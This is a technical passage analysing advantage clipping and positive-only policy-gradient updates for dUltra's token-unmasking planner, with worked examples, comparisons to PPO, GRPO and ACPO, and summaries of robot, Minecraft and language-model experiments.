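ACPO uses an α of 2 or 3. An action whose product falls outside this range has no effect on the update, whether it did very badly or very well, but moderate penalties still apply. Across four models, ACPO's best accuracy during training was 1.6 to 4.0 points higher than PPO's and 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than GRPO's.

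To support this rule, they prove that it gives a smaller mean squared update than PPO's clip when both keep the same share of actions. The proof assumes that the average size of the gradients of log π does not depend on the product, in which case dropping the largest products is clearly the best way to shrink the update. The convergence proof is for a related algorithm that scales large advantages down instead of discarding them, so it does not directly apply to this rule.

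ACPO also removes PPO's limit on lowering an action's probability. PPO stops at a ratio of 0.8, whereas ACPO continues with a gradient proportional to ρ. Tian and colleagues saw collapse at ratios below 0.8 when they widened the clip and used very old data. It is not known whether ACPO would also collapse with data that old.

### What can act on fresh rollouts

All of these remedies depend on the ratio between the current policy and the one that produced the data. The next table shows this dependence for an action with an advantage of −1. Each entry is the coefficient of ∇ log π, so zero means the action contributes nothing to the gradient. The entries for the tapered method assume a rollout with only this action.

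| Method | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Dual-clip PPO, c = 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| ABC-GRPO | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tapered REINFORCE | −0.01 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ACPO, α = 3 | −0.01 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| μ-GRPO | −0.01 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

dUltra takes one update per batch, so ρ is 1 and every method in the table gives the plain penalty. Repeated suppression of old rollouts cannot explain its collapse, unless the software that generated the rollouts computed noticeably different probabilities from the software that trained on them. Tian and colleagues mention such discrepancies as a common source of slightly off-policy data.

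ACPO is the only method that could still have an effect at ρ = 1, if an advantage exceeded α. This cannot happen on fresh data in Huang and colleagues' GRPO runs. After division by the standard deviation, the absolute value of an advantage is at most 1.73 in a group of four, where α was 2, and at most 2.65 in a group of eight, where α was 3.

dUltra does not divide by the standard deviation, so there α would matter, and probably in the wrong way. Suppose 11 of 12 maths answers are right and take the same number of steps, and α is 2. A wrong answer that took ten steps fewer has an advantage of −1.65 and stays in the update. A wrong answer that took ten steps more has −2.02 and drops out. ACPO would keep the fast failure, which teaches the planner to wait, and discard the slow one, which teaches it to hurry.

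Lowering the baseline would not help much either, because on fresh rollouts it leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates far noisier. In the group of ten rollouts with nine successes, lowering V from 0.9 to 0 removes the failure's negative advantage but raises the sum of squared advantages from 0.9 to 9.

That leaves concentration and misplaced blame, helped somewhat by reveals that stay in the data however rare they become. Together they could let a single failure dominate an update to dUltra's planner. They do not determine the direction of that update, however, and the planner would drift steadily towards inaction only if most of the failures were fast. Multiplying the negative advantages by a constant between 0 and 1 would weaken such failures even on fresh data. Chen and colleagues' rule sets the constant to zero.

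## What does setting negative advantages to zero do to the objective?

With C = 0, every rollout that scored below its group's average drops out of the update. In the earlier group of four rollouts at p = 0.2, the total push on the logit was −0.68, to which the fast failure contributed −0.72. Without that failure, the three right answers contribute +0.28, −0.12 and −0.12, a total of +0.04. Clipping therefore removes the pressure towards inaction without adding much pressure towards speed.

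The table compares this group with two variants. The last column gives the value of p at which the clipped push would be zero.

| Group | Full update | Clipped update | Clipped push is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right answers, failure at pass 2 | −0.68 | +0.04 | p = 0.21 |
| Three right answers, failure at pass 12 | +2.62 | −0.11 | p = 0.19 |
| The three right answers alone | +0.28 | +0.12 | p = 0.33 |

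After clipping, it hardly matters whether the failure was fast or slow, because it affects the update only through the group mean.

Clipping also weakens the useful push towards speed. When the rollouts in a group differ only in speed, most of that push comes from the slow ones, which have negative advantages. For a single token at p = 0.1, with the true average as the baseline, only about 26% of it comes from rollouts faster than average. The remaining push still grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so a clipped planner that became too slow would speed up again, but with a weaker correction.

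### Imitating the better rollouts

*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the policy gradient as a weighted form of maximum likelihood, which moves the policy towards actions with positive advantages and away from those with negative ones. Supervised learning also uses maximum likelihood, training a network to make given examples more probable. Once clipping removes the negative advantages, the update is supervised learning on the policy's own better rollouts, weighted by their advantages.

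In the four-rollout group, the clipped push is S − p × T, where S is the sum of the positive advantages and T is the sum of each positive advantage times its number of passes K. S is 1.2 and T is 5.8, so the push is zero at p = 1.2/5.8, or about 0.21. This is one divided by the average number of passes in the better rollouts, weighted by advantage. These three rollouts push p up when it is below that value and down when it is above, so imitating them moves p toward 0.21.

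The full update has no such target. The four advantages sum to zero, so S disappears and the push is −3.4 × p, which is negative at every p. Repeating this update on the same batch would keep lowering p towards zero. dUltra uses each batch only once, so this matters less than it would if dUltra reused old rollouts. But a clipped planner can stop acting only if its better rollouts are slow in batch after batch, which the speed term makes less likely.

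Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, used the same rule and wrote that it prevents the policy gradient from reducing the probabilities of sampled actions. Each rollout's own contribution never reduces the probabilities of the actions sampled in it, but the total gradient can. For instance, imitating the two slower right answers makes the planner less likely to reveal a token early, which is what the third right answer did.

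*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) gave negative advantages extra weight and repeated the training with identical settings. One run stayed fairly stable, while another collapsed after about 78 steps, which suggests that suppression can be erratic. Imitation, however, reduces variety. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy collapsed most severely when training used only tokens with non-negative advantages.

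### A preference for gambles

The clipped update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble gives 0.75 on average, so the safe action is better. The policy's average reward is 0.875, which is therefore the baseline in a large group.

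| | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average advantage | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Average advantage after clipping | +0.125 | +0.53 |

A winning gamble has an advantage of 2.125 and happens a quarter of the time, so it contributes 0.53 to the gamble's average advantage. The losses would bring that average down to −0.125, but clipping sets their advantages to zero. The clipped update therefore moves the policy towards the gamble, which is the worse action. This happens however often the policy already gambles, so the policy ends up always gambling, with an average reward of 0.75 instead of 1. At equal probabilities, the safe action's reward would have to be more than 1.65, over twice the gamble's average, for the clipped update to move the policy towards the safe action.

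That difference is a risk premium, the average reward a learner gives up for a chance at a large reward. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) derives a family of learners with such preferences by applying a curved function to the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. Clipping is a crude version of such a function, with a slope of one when the outcome is better than expected and zero when it is worse. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents to choose between a certain and a risky payoff and found that the risk premium they would accept changed with a parameter that sets their attitude to risk.

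Two proofs about clipped updates don't rule this out, because they clip an action's expected advantage, whereas dUltra clips the advantage of each sampled rollout, which includes the effect of luck. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best policy remains a fixed point of the clipped update. *ReLU to the Rescue* (Jesson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the update maximizes a lower bound on the policy's value plus an extra term. The gamble's expected advantage is negative, so clipping that expectation gives zero and the update favors the safe action. Zhao and colleagues also warn that misleading random rewards can lead their method to a worse policy.

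The bias depends on the group size. The next table gives the average push per rollout on the gamble's logit when the policy gambles half the time.

| Rollouts per group | Full update | Clipped update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.031 | +0.020 |
| 12 | −0.057 | +0.079 |
| Very many | −0.063 | +0.102 |

In a small group, a lucky reward raises the mean it is compared with. If one of two rollouts earns a reward of 3 and the other takes the safe reward of 1, the mean is 2 and the win has an advantage of only 1. Larger groups improve the full update because their baseline is more accurate, but they also increase the bias from clipping.

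Hurrying is the risky choice for dUltra's planner. Suppose a careful rollout on a maths problem takes 60 steps and is always right, which earns 0.8 points before the format and teacher terms. A hasty rollout takes 10 steps and is right 40% of the time, so it earns either 1.8 or −0.2 points, and 0.6 on average. If the planner does each half the time, the average advantages after clipping are +0.1 for careful rollouts and +0.44 for hasty ones. Clipping may therefore prevent inaction partly by favouring speed too much. It is unknown whether this reduced dUltra's accuracy.

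The bias comes from subtracting a baseline and then clipping. Without a baseline, the safe-or-gamble example has no negative values to clip, and the average signals of 1 and 0.75 would rank the two actions correctly. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) similarly learns only from rollouts with a positive reward and sets the advantage to a constant times the reward, because subtracting the mean can turn a correct answer that scored slightly below average into a negative example. However, removing the baseline makes individual updates much noisier. dUltra's rewards can also be negative, and discarding the negative ones would introduce a bias again.

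### When the bias is harmless or useful

If the only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, clipping does not change the average direction of the update on a single question. On average, the full update follows the gradient of the success rate q. The clipped update keeps only the successes, each with an advantage of about 1 − q, so it follows the same gradient multiplied by 1 − q. The steps become shorter on easy questions, and a question with q = 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one with q = 0.9.

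*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the choice of advantage determines which function of the success rate, q, training maximizes. For the clipped update, this function is q − q²/2, which is half the probability that at least one of two attempts is right, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². Clipping therefore replaces the average success rate with a similar objective, and a policy that is always right maximizes both.

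A gentler version of this reweighting may help. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an objective that shifts from the average reward towards the maximum as a coefficient β grows. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, apply this objective to diffusion language models, using a larger β when more of the text is hidden. They prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the objective only rescales the advantages, so failures still have negative advantages. At β = 1, a question with q = 0.1 gets about 2.2 times the weight of one with q = 0.9.

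On AIME 2024, the method raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 3.9% with GRPO to 9.6%. The true gain may be smaller, because Yu and colleagues chose checkpoints and values of β using the same benchmarks, and their error bars cover repeated testing but not repeated training. The result supports giving hard questions more weight, but the experiment didn't test discarding failures, because the method keeps them.

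Clipping also shrinks the update unevenly across questions. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of right-or-wrong rewards within a group of G rollouts as q(1 − q)(G − 1)/G. On average, the positive advantages add up to G times this variance. For a group of 12, the sum is 2.75 at q = 0.5, 0.99 at q = 0.9 and 0.11 at q = 0.99. dUltra still divides by all 12 rollouts after clipping, which does not correct the shrinkage. AdamW largely restores the overall step size, but not the balance between easy and hard questions.

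Clipping can shrink the useful signal more than the noise. If the rollouts' gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, clipping multiplies the noise by √(1 − q) and the signal by 1 − q. At q = 0.9, this leaves 32% of the noise and 10% of the signal. Less noise is therefore a poor explanation for the stability of dUltra's clipped run, unless failures produce much larger gradients than successes.

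Favouring gambles can help when an agent would otherwise give up too early. In the earlier break-even example, where each attempt loses 1 point and a success earns 10, the full update discourages attempts when fewer than 10% succeed. If the agent tries half the time, the clipped update encourages attempts once about 3.5% succeed. At a 1% success rate, the clipped update discourages attempts only until the agent tries about 10% of the time. Below that, the rare successes outweigh the small positive advantage of doing nothing. The agent therefore keeps practising and may become skilled enough to pass the 10% break-even rate. This calculation describes the average over large groups, and with 12 rollouts most groups would contain no successes.

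Zhao and colleagues designed their method for a related problem, in which several agents learn to cooperate and a good action can earn a low reward because the other agents have not yet learned their part. Ignoring that low reward keeps the agent from abandoning the action before the others improve. Scheller and colleagues expected clipping to be most useful when returns vary a lot, because poor estimates of the baseline can then discourage good behaviour. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' warning about random rewards, because the effect of clipping depends on where the variation comes from. Clipping helps when bad outcomes come from something that training will correct, such as an unskilled partner or a poor baseline, and it misleads when they come from chance that will always be there. dUltra could have both kinds of bad outcome, since its language model improves during training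 but some clashes between words are unavoidable.

### Bad groups and rare disasters

With clipping, the policy still learns to imitate a bad rollout if it is better than the others in its group. If all 12 answers to a maths question are wrong, the policy learns to imitate those that took fewer steps or got a higher teacher score, because they have positive advantages. Clipping would therefore not have stopped Jazbec and colleagues' planner from learning to reveal everything at once.

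A wrong answer can also get a positive advantage when another rollout in its group scores very low. Suppose seven answers are right and four are wrong, all after 20 steps, and the twelfth rollout is wrong and takes 1,100 steps. Counting only correctness and steps, the twelfth scores −22 and pulls the group mean down to about −1.03. The other four wrong answers each score −0.4, so their advantages are about +0.63 and are not clipped.

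*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem in language models with length penalties, where wrong answers can get positive advantages and long correct answers can get negative ones. Its remedy is also called advantage clipping, but unlike dUltra's, it adjusts the advantages so that they are always positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones.

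The most serious weakness of clipping at zero is that a rare disaster can make the policy more likely to repeat the action that caused it. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 in 99% of cases and −100 in the rest, for an average of −0.01. If all 12 rollouts take this action and one ends in disaster, the mean reward is −7.42. Under the full update, the disaster's advantage of −92.58 cancels the +8.42 of each of the other 11, as it should when all the rollouts took the same action. Clipping removes the −92.58 but keeps the other advantages, which are positive only because the disaster lowered the mean, so the update reinforces the action.

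If half of the rollouts had taken a safe action instead, those would have received slightly more total credit than the lucky risky ones, so the update would have pointed in the right direction. But the signal would have been only a small fraction of its size with negative advantages kept. Keeping them has a drawback too, however. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) points out that a rare action with a negative advantage can disproportionately distort the direction of the update.

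The weakness is tolerable in dUltra because its worst ordinary outcome is a slow wrong answer. It would be dangerous in a robot that rarely falls but breaks when it does.

### Choosing the threshold

A strongly negative threshold C keeps most failures. On maths, where a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong answer of average speed has an advantage of roughly −2q, where q is the fraction of attempts that succeed. A threshold of −1 would therefore drop these wrong answers only when q is above one half, where failures are rare and their advantages are most concentrated. Slow right answers would stay in the update, so the planner would still learn from their slowness. But close to the threshold, the rule would drop slow failures before fast ones, which is the wrong order for preventing inaction.

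A positive threshold keeps only the best rollouts, and how strict it is depends on the scale of the rewards. If 11 of 12 maths answers are right and equally fast, each of the 11 has an advantage of about +0.17. A threshold of 0.1 keeps all 11, while a threshold of 0.2 drops them all, so the planner learns nothing from the group.

Setting the threshold by rank avoids this dependence on scale. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) train a network to propose formulas that fit a set of data, and they maximize the average reward of only the top fraction of its proposals. That suits a search, because the user keeps only the best formula. *A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) uses the top 5% and subtracts their average reward, so some of those proposals still get negative weights. In a group of 12, the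 top 5% would be less than one rollout. dUltra's users also get a single answer to each question, so the average matters more to them than the best of many attempts.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a softer rule, which multiplies negative advantages by a constant η between 0 and 1. In the worked examples, η must be above about 0.62 for the update to favour the safe action over the gamble, but below about 0.06 to keep the fast failure in the four-rollout group from pushing p down.

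## What have experiments with positive-only updates found?

Since at least 2007, researchers have trained agents only on actions that turned out better than expected. In simulated robots and games, this has often made training more stable. Language models trained only on their correct answers improve quickly, but their answers become less varied, and methods that also use wrong answers tend to do as well or slightly better in the end.

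### Continuous actions and repeated updates

Many robot controllers choose a continuous quantity, such as the torque at a joint. The network outputs a mean and a variance, and the agent draws its action from the bell curve they define. In 2007, van Hasselt and Wiering used a positive-only rule for continuous actions in their algorithm CACLA. According to *PPO-CMA* (Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues, 2018), CACLA moves the mean towards an action whenever its advantage is positive. Van Hasselt and Wiering also observed that learning from actions with negative advantages could do harm.

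CACLA uses only the sign of the advantage, so it doesn't share dUltra's preference for gambles. In the earlier example, the safe action always beat the average and the gamble beat it a quarter of the time, so CACLA favours the safe action. It has the opposite weakness, because it also favours actions that usually do slightly better than average but occasionally do much worse.

Hämäläinen and colleagues explain why negative advantages are risky when an algorithm reuses a batch of data. If actions are drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, each update moves the mean μ by the step size times A × (a − μ), where a is the action and A is its advantage. With an advantage of +1 and a step size of 0.1, each repetition closes a tenth of the gap between the mean and the action, so the mean settles on the action. With an advantage of −1, each repetition widens the gap by a tenth, making it nearly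 14,000 times as large after 100 repetitions. If the advantages in the batch sum to zero, μ cancels out and the mean moves by the same amount with each update. Training does not diverge in this way if the agent collects new data after each update.

PPO's ratio clip also prevents the divergence, but Hämäläinen and colleagues found that PPO could shrink the variance too early, so the agent stopped exploring before it reached the best action. They removed the ratio clip and trained only on positive advantages.

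Positive-only training can shrink the variance too. Suppose the reward increases linearly with the action, and the policy is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If we fit a new normal distribution to the better-than-average actions, weighted by their advantages, its mean is 1.25 higher, but its standard deviation is only 0.66 because the good actions all lie on one side. Repeating this makes each step about a third smaller than the last, so the policy stalls after moving about 3.6 of its original standard deviations, even though the reward is still rising.

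PPO-CMA avoids this by updating the variance before the mean. The same good actions have a spread of 1.41 when measured from the old mean, so the policy explores more widely while it makes progress.

Hämäläinen and colleagues compared versions of the method on nine simulated control tasks, with five runs per task, and scaled the results so that the full method scored 1. The simplest positive-only version scored 0.57. Updating the variance first raised this to 0.71, and also training the variance on older data raised it to 0.82.

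The rest of the gain came from reusing the bad actions more safely. The full method reflects each one across the mean and treats the reflection as a good action, with less weight if it is far away. The discarded actions therefore contained useful information. None of these versions used ordinary negative advantages, so the comparison does not show how much dropping them helped.

Reflection would not work for an unmasking planner. If the planner fails because it waited only once before revealing a token, the mirror image of its behavior is to reveal the token immediately, so it would learn to hurry even more.

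Self-imitation learning, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains an agent to repeat past decisions that turned out better than expected. V-MPO (2019) keeps the better half of the samples in each batch. This rule can be much stricter than dUltra's when most attempts succeed. If 11 of 12 answers are right and equally fast, dUltra's rule keeps all 11, while V-MPO's would keep six.

### A pretrained agent in Minecraft

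The closest precedent for dUltra is the Minecraft agent of Scheller and colleagues, which also began by imitating existing behaviour and got worse under ordinary reinforcement learning. It had to collect a diamond within 15 minutes of play. It earned a reward for each item needed along the way, and later items earned much more. Scheller and colleagues first trained it on recordings of human players and then gave it eight million frames of practice.

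| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.2 |
| Plain reinforcement learning after imitation | 2.9 |
| Plus replay of earlier experience | 9.6 |
| Plus a separate network for the baseline | 15.7 |
| Plus advantage clipping | 27.1 |
| Plus CLEAR instead of advantage clipping | 37.5 |
| Plus both | 39.9 |

Advantage clipping raised the score from 15.7 to 27.1, where each score is an average over three training runs with 100 test episodes per run. CLEAR, which penalizes the agent for drifting away from its past behaviour, raised it more. Adding clipping to CLEAR raised the score by only another 2.4 points, and the standard deviation across runs was 8.1, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

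The agent rarely reached the late, valuable parts of the task, so most updates came from the early parts and overwrote what it had learned from humans about the rest. Clipping and CLEAR both reduced this forgetting, which is probably why they helped. This suggests testing dUltra with the negative advantages kept and a penalty added when the planner drifts from its pretrained behaviour. If that also prevented the collapse, the planner might only need a constraint that keeps it close to that behaviour.

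### Simulated robots and video games

Jesson and colleagues tested positive-only updates on a wider range of tasks. Their method also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the network's output can change. In simulated robot tasks, they removed one component of the method at a time, tuned each version separately and trained it ten times. Restoring the negative advantages was one of the two changes that hurt performance most.

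The full method beat PPO on these robots when it ran one simulation at a time, but PPO did better with 2,048 simulations in parallel. On ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, the method did better than PPO on eight games, about equally well on five and worse on three. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of dropping negative advantages, because the methods differ in other ways.

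The robot tasks suit the rule well because their simulated physics is largely deterministic. Good results seldom come from luck, so the rule's bias toward risky actions does little damage. The algorithm also makes several updates from each batch without a ratio clip, so part of the benefit may come from preventing the divergence that Hämäläinen and colleagues describe.

Their theorem assumes that rewards are never negative. dUltra's reward is often negative, so the theorem would not apply to dUltra even if dUltra clipped expected advantages instead of sampled ones.

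### Training language models on right answers only

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with RAFT, which samples several answers to each question, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. They trained two models on a large set of maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, with four answers per question. The table gives the average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

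| Training method | Learns from wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other. It learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its entropy then fell quickly and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of exploration.

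Their other experiments suggest that it matters a lot which wrong answers are penalized. Reinforce, the plain policy gradient with PPO's ratio clip added, gave right answers +1 and wrong answers −1 without subtracting a group mean. If all four answers to a question were wrong, it penalized all four, and training on such questions did substantial harm. GRPO gives all four answers an advantage of zero in that case. Reinforce-Rej drops questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and it matched GRPO.

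dUltra does not have this protection, because wrong answers to the same question still differ in speed and teacher score.

### Accuracy over many attempts

A model can get better at answering on the first try while losing the ability to find other solutions. Researchers detect this with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves half of the problems and never the rest. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts the first reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%.

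In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used this measure to separate the effects of rewards and penalties. They trained one copy of a model only on its right answers, with a reward of +1, another only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1, and further copies with PPO and GRPO. All the training runs used the same 7,500 maths problems, with eight answers per problem.

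Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on right answers improved Pass@1, but the model's entropy dropped quickly, and with more than eight attempts it did worse than before training. Training only on wrong answers gave a comparable Pass@1, kept entropy close to its original level and improved Pass@k for up to 256 attempts. PPO and GRPO fell between the two in entropy.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues switched this mode off and tested whether training could recover that ability. On the MATH test set, training with penalties alone raised Pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% the model scores with the mode switched on. Training on right answers alone did not improve the model. Zhu and colleagues think this training strengthened what the model already did most often and suppressed the better method.

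These results partly conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues. Penalty-only training also penalizes answers to questions that the model got wrong on every attempt, yet it worked well here. The difference may arise because Xiong and colleagues used harder questions and half as many answers per question, so their models probably failed every attempt more often.

### Why learning from successes narrows the policy

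Zhu and colleagues explain the loss of variety at the level of individual tokens. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the logits of all the others, including those that would have led to another right answer. Penalizing it instead raises their logits in proportion to their current probabilities.

Suppose a model starts a solution with algebra 50% of the time, a diagram 30% and a guess 20%, and only the guess fails. Before scaling by the learning rate, the policy gradient changes the logits as follows.

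| Update | Algebra | Diagram | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward one algebra answer | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Reward one diagram answer | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Penalize one guess | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.80 |
| Average effect of rewards only | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| Average effect of penalties only | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

Reinforcing only correct answers and penalizing only wrong ones produce exactly the same change on average, because raising the probability of success is the same as lowering the probability of failure. This holds for any question with right-or-wrong rewards, as long as the rollouts come from the current model and the loss is not divided by answer length. The token-by-token explanation is therefore incomplete. The differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must come from something this average leaves out, such as sampling noise or repeated updates on the same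 batch.

Sampling noise could account for much of it. Suppose a model always solves a question and uses either of two methods half the time. If eight samples happen to contain five of one method and three of the other, rewarding all eight raises the logit of the more common method by 5 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 1, which makes that method more likely in the next samples. Both methods always succeed, so the rewards never pull the policy back to an even mix. The random changes also get smaller as one method takes over, so the policy tends to stay with that method.

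When every answer to a question is right, penalty-only training makes no update because there are no wrong answers to penalize. GRPO also makes no update, with or without dUltra's clip, because every advantage is zero. If nine of ten answers are right, dUltra's rule gives each right answer a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 in RAFT. Training with dUltra's rule should therefore reduce the variety of answers more slowly than the methods that Xiong and Zhu tested.

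A formula that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, discuss leads to a similar conclusion. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π, A),

times the step size. Entropy falls when the answers that are already likely also have the highest advantages. With right-or-wrong rewards, clipping at zero multiplies this covariance by 1 − q, where q is the success rate, so by this formula it should slow the loss of entropy.

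However, the formula leaves out ratio clipping and the smaller effects of sampling noise. It predicts constant entropy when rewards are random, but Chen, Li and colleagues found that ratio clipping lowered entropy in that case. They also found that lower entropy does not by itself make a model more accurate.

### Collapse when the negative advantages stay

Keeping the negative advantages does not guarantee variety. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models with GRPO and two variants, DAPO and GSPO, all of which learn from wrong answers. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped abruptly in several runs. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model did not reliably prevent the drop.

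Huang, Xu and Li attribute the drop in accuracy to a loss of strategies. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that an update strengthens or weakens together. In practice, these groups roughly match different methods of solving a problem. They prove that, under assumptions about step size and answer length, training concentrates on one strategy per question. They argue that accuracy must eventually fall because a model needs several strategies to do well on varied problems.

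Their warning signal measures how closely the gradients of the rollouts in a group align. Each gradient is that of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The signal is the squared length of the sum of these gradients, divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and rises as they point in more similar directions. In the GRPO run they describe in detail, the signal crossed their alarm level of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

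To prevent the loss, they gave the model prompts suggesting four different methods for each question and added a penalty that slowed any method whose correct answers were gaining probability faster than the others'. On the 2026 AIME, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43.3% with GRPO to 56.7%. Adding only the prompts to GRPO left accuracy at 43.3%, so the gain depended on the penalty. The penalty pushes the model back towards a mix of methods, which rewards for success alone do not do.

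The study shows that a policy can lose variety even when negative advantages are not clipped. It did not include positive-only training, so it cannot show whether dropping negative advantages makes this collapse more likely.

### Credit for individual steps

Discarding a failed rollout also discards its good steps. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each step its own reward. Another language model reads the finished rollout and marks which parts of the task each step completed, broke or repaired. A step gets a positive reward for making progress and a negative one for undoing it. The reward for progress is smaller if that progress depends on an uncorrected mistake.

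Experiments on maths problems compared these step rewards with a single score per answer based on the same annotations. Step rewards raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.2% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 79.1% to 79.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Only 3.5% and 1.2% of the credited steps, respectively, had negative rewards, so these gains came almost entirely from placing positive credit better. The main ablations do not compare signed rewards with a version that sets only the negative ones to zero.

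The most relevant ablation varied how much credit a small model received for progress made after a mistake. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the model succeeded 90.2% of the time with full credit, 94.3% with moderately discounted credit, and 84.2% with no credit.

Step rewards can also stop an agent from finishing or starting its task. On a question-answering task, an agent rewarded only for progress eventually kept searching without giving an answer, while one rewarded only for committing to an answer stopped searching. An agent trained with both rewards answered 41.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO, the method it builds on.

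### How far the results apply to an unmasking planner

The experiments on robots and Minecraft support clipping negative advantages most clearly when training reuses old data. PPO-CMA makes many updates per batch, and the Minecraft agent trained mostly on replayed experience. dUltra makes only one update per batch, so it does not need clipping for this reason. But like the Minecraft agent, it had useful skills before reinforcement learning began and lost them when it learned from every advantage, including the negative ones.

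A strong starting policy also makes positive-only learning practical, because it produces enough successes to imitate. If successes are rare, most groups contain none, and a clipped update can then reinforce inaction when doing nothing incurs little penalty.

Clipping negative advantages to zero discards more useful information when successes are common. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites research in which models learned much more from near-misses than from random errors. A planner's near-misses might include a right answer that took one pass longer than average or a wrong answer with a single clash between words, and clipping removes both.

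Clipping probably harms dUltra less than the language-model results suggest. In Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only training, the model learned even from questions where every answer was wrong. dUltra would not get this benefit even without clipping, because subtracting the group mean removes any penalty that all the rollouts share. The damage from positive-only training also appeared mainly when the model had many attempts at a question, while a dUltra user normally wants one answer.

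Loss of variety could help a diffusion model. In the poker example, a model that always outputs the same hand can reveal both words at once without mismatching them. Some of the confidence that dUltra's language model gained in training may come from the same loss of variety that lowers Pass@k in other models.

Too little variety would still slow training. If a planner reveals a pair of tokens together 99.9% of the time, about 99% of groups of 12 rollouts contain none that reveals them separately. The planner cannot learn from those groups whether separating the tokens would be better. Chen and colleagues' dUltra results give average accuracy for single answers, which would not reveal a loss of variety. Measuring Pass@k before and after training would show how much variety the language model lost, and the spread of the planner's probabilities would show whether the planner had stopped exploring.

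## Can the reward or the action space be changed so that inaction does not pay?

Advantage clipping doesn't change the reward, only which rollouts the planner learns from. Designers can also change what they reward, or remove the option of doing nothing. The most direct evidence comes from Jazbec and colleagues at Apple, who published their planner in December 2025 and revised the paper in June 2026. They kept the negative advantages and compared two ways of penalizing time.

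### Adding or multiplying the cost of time

They trained their planner, which has about 300,000 parameters, from random weights on roughly 15,000 questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, with eight rollouts per question. LLaDA stayed frozen and always wrote its most likely token, so rollouts for the same question differed only because of the planner's decisions.

Let r be the correctness score of the answer, K the number of passes and T the maximum number of passes. The additive reward is

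r − α × K/T,

and the multiplicative reward is

r × (1 − K/T)^α,

where α sets how much speed matters. The table gives both for a limit of 256 passes.

| Reward | Right, 32 passes | Right, 64 passes | Wrong, 32 passes | Wrong, 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, α = 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Multiplicative, α = 3 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative, α = 10 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

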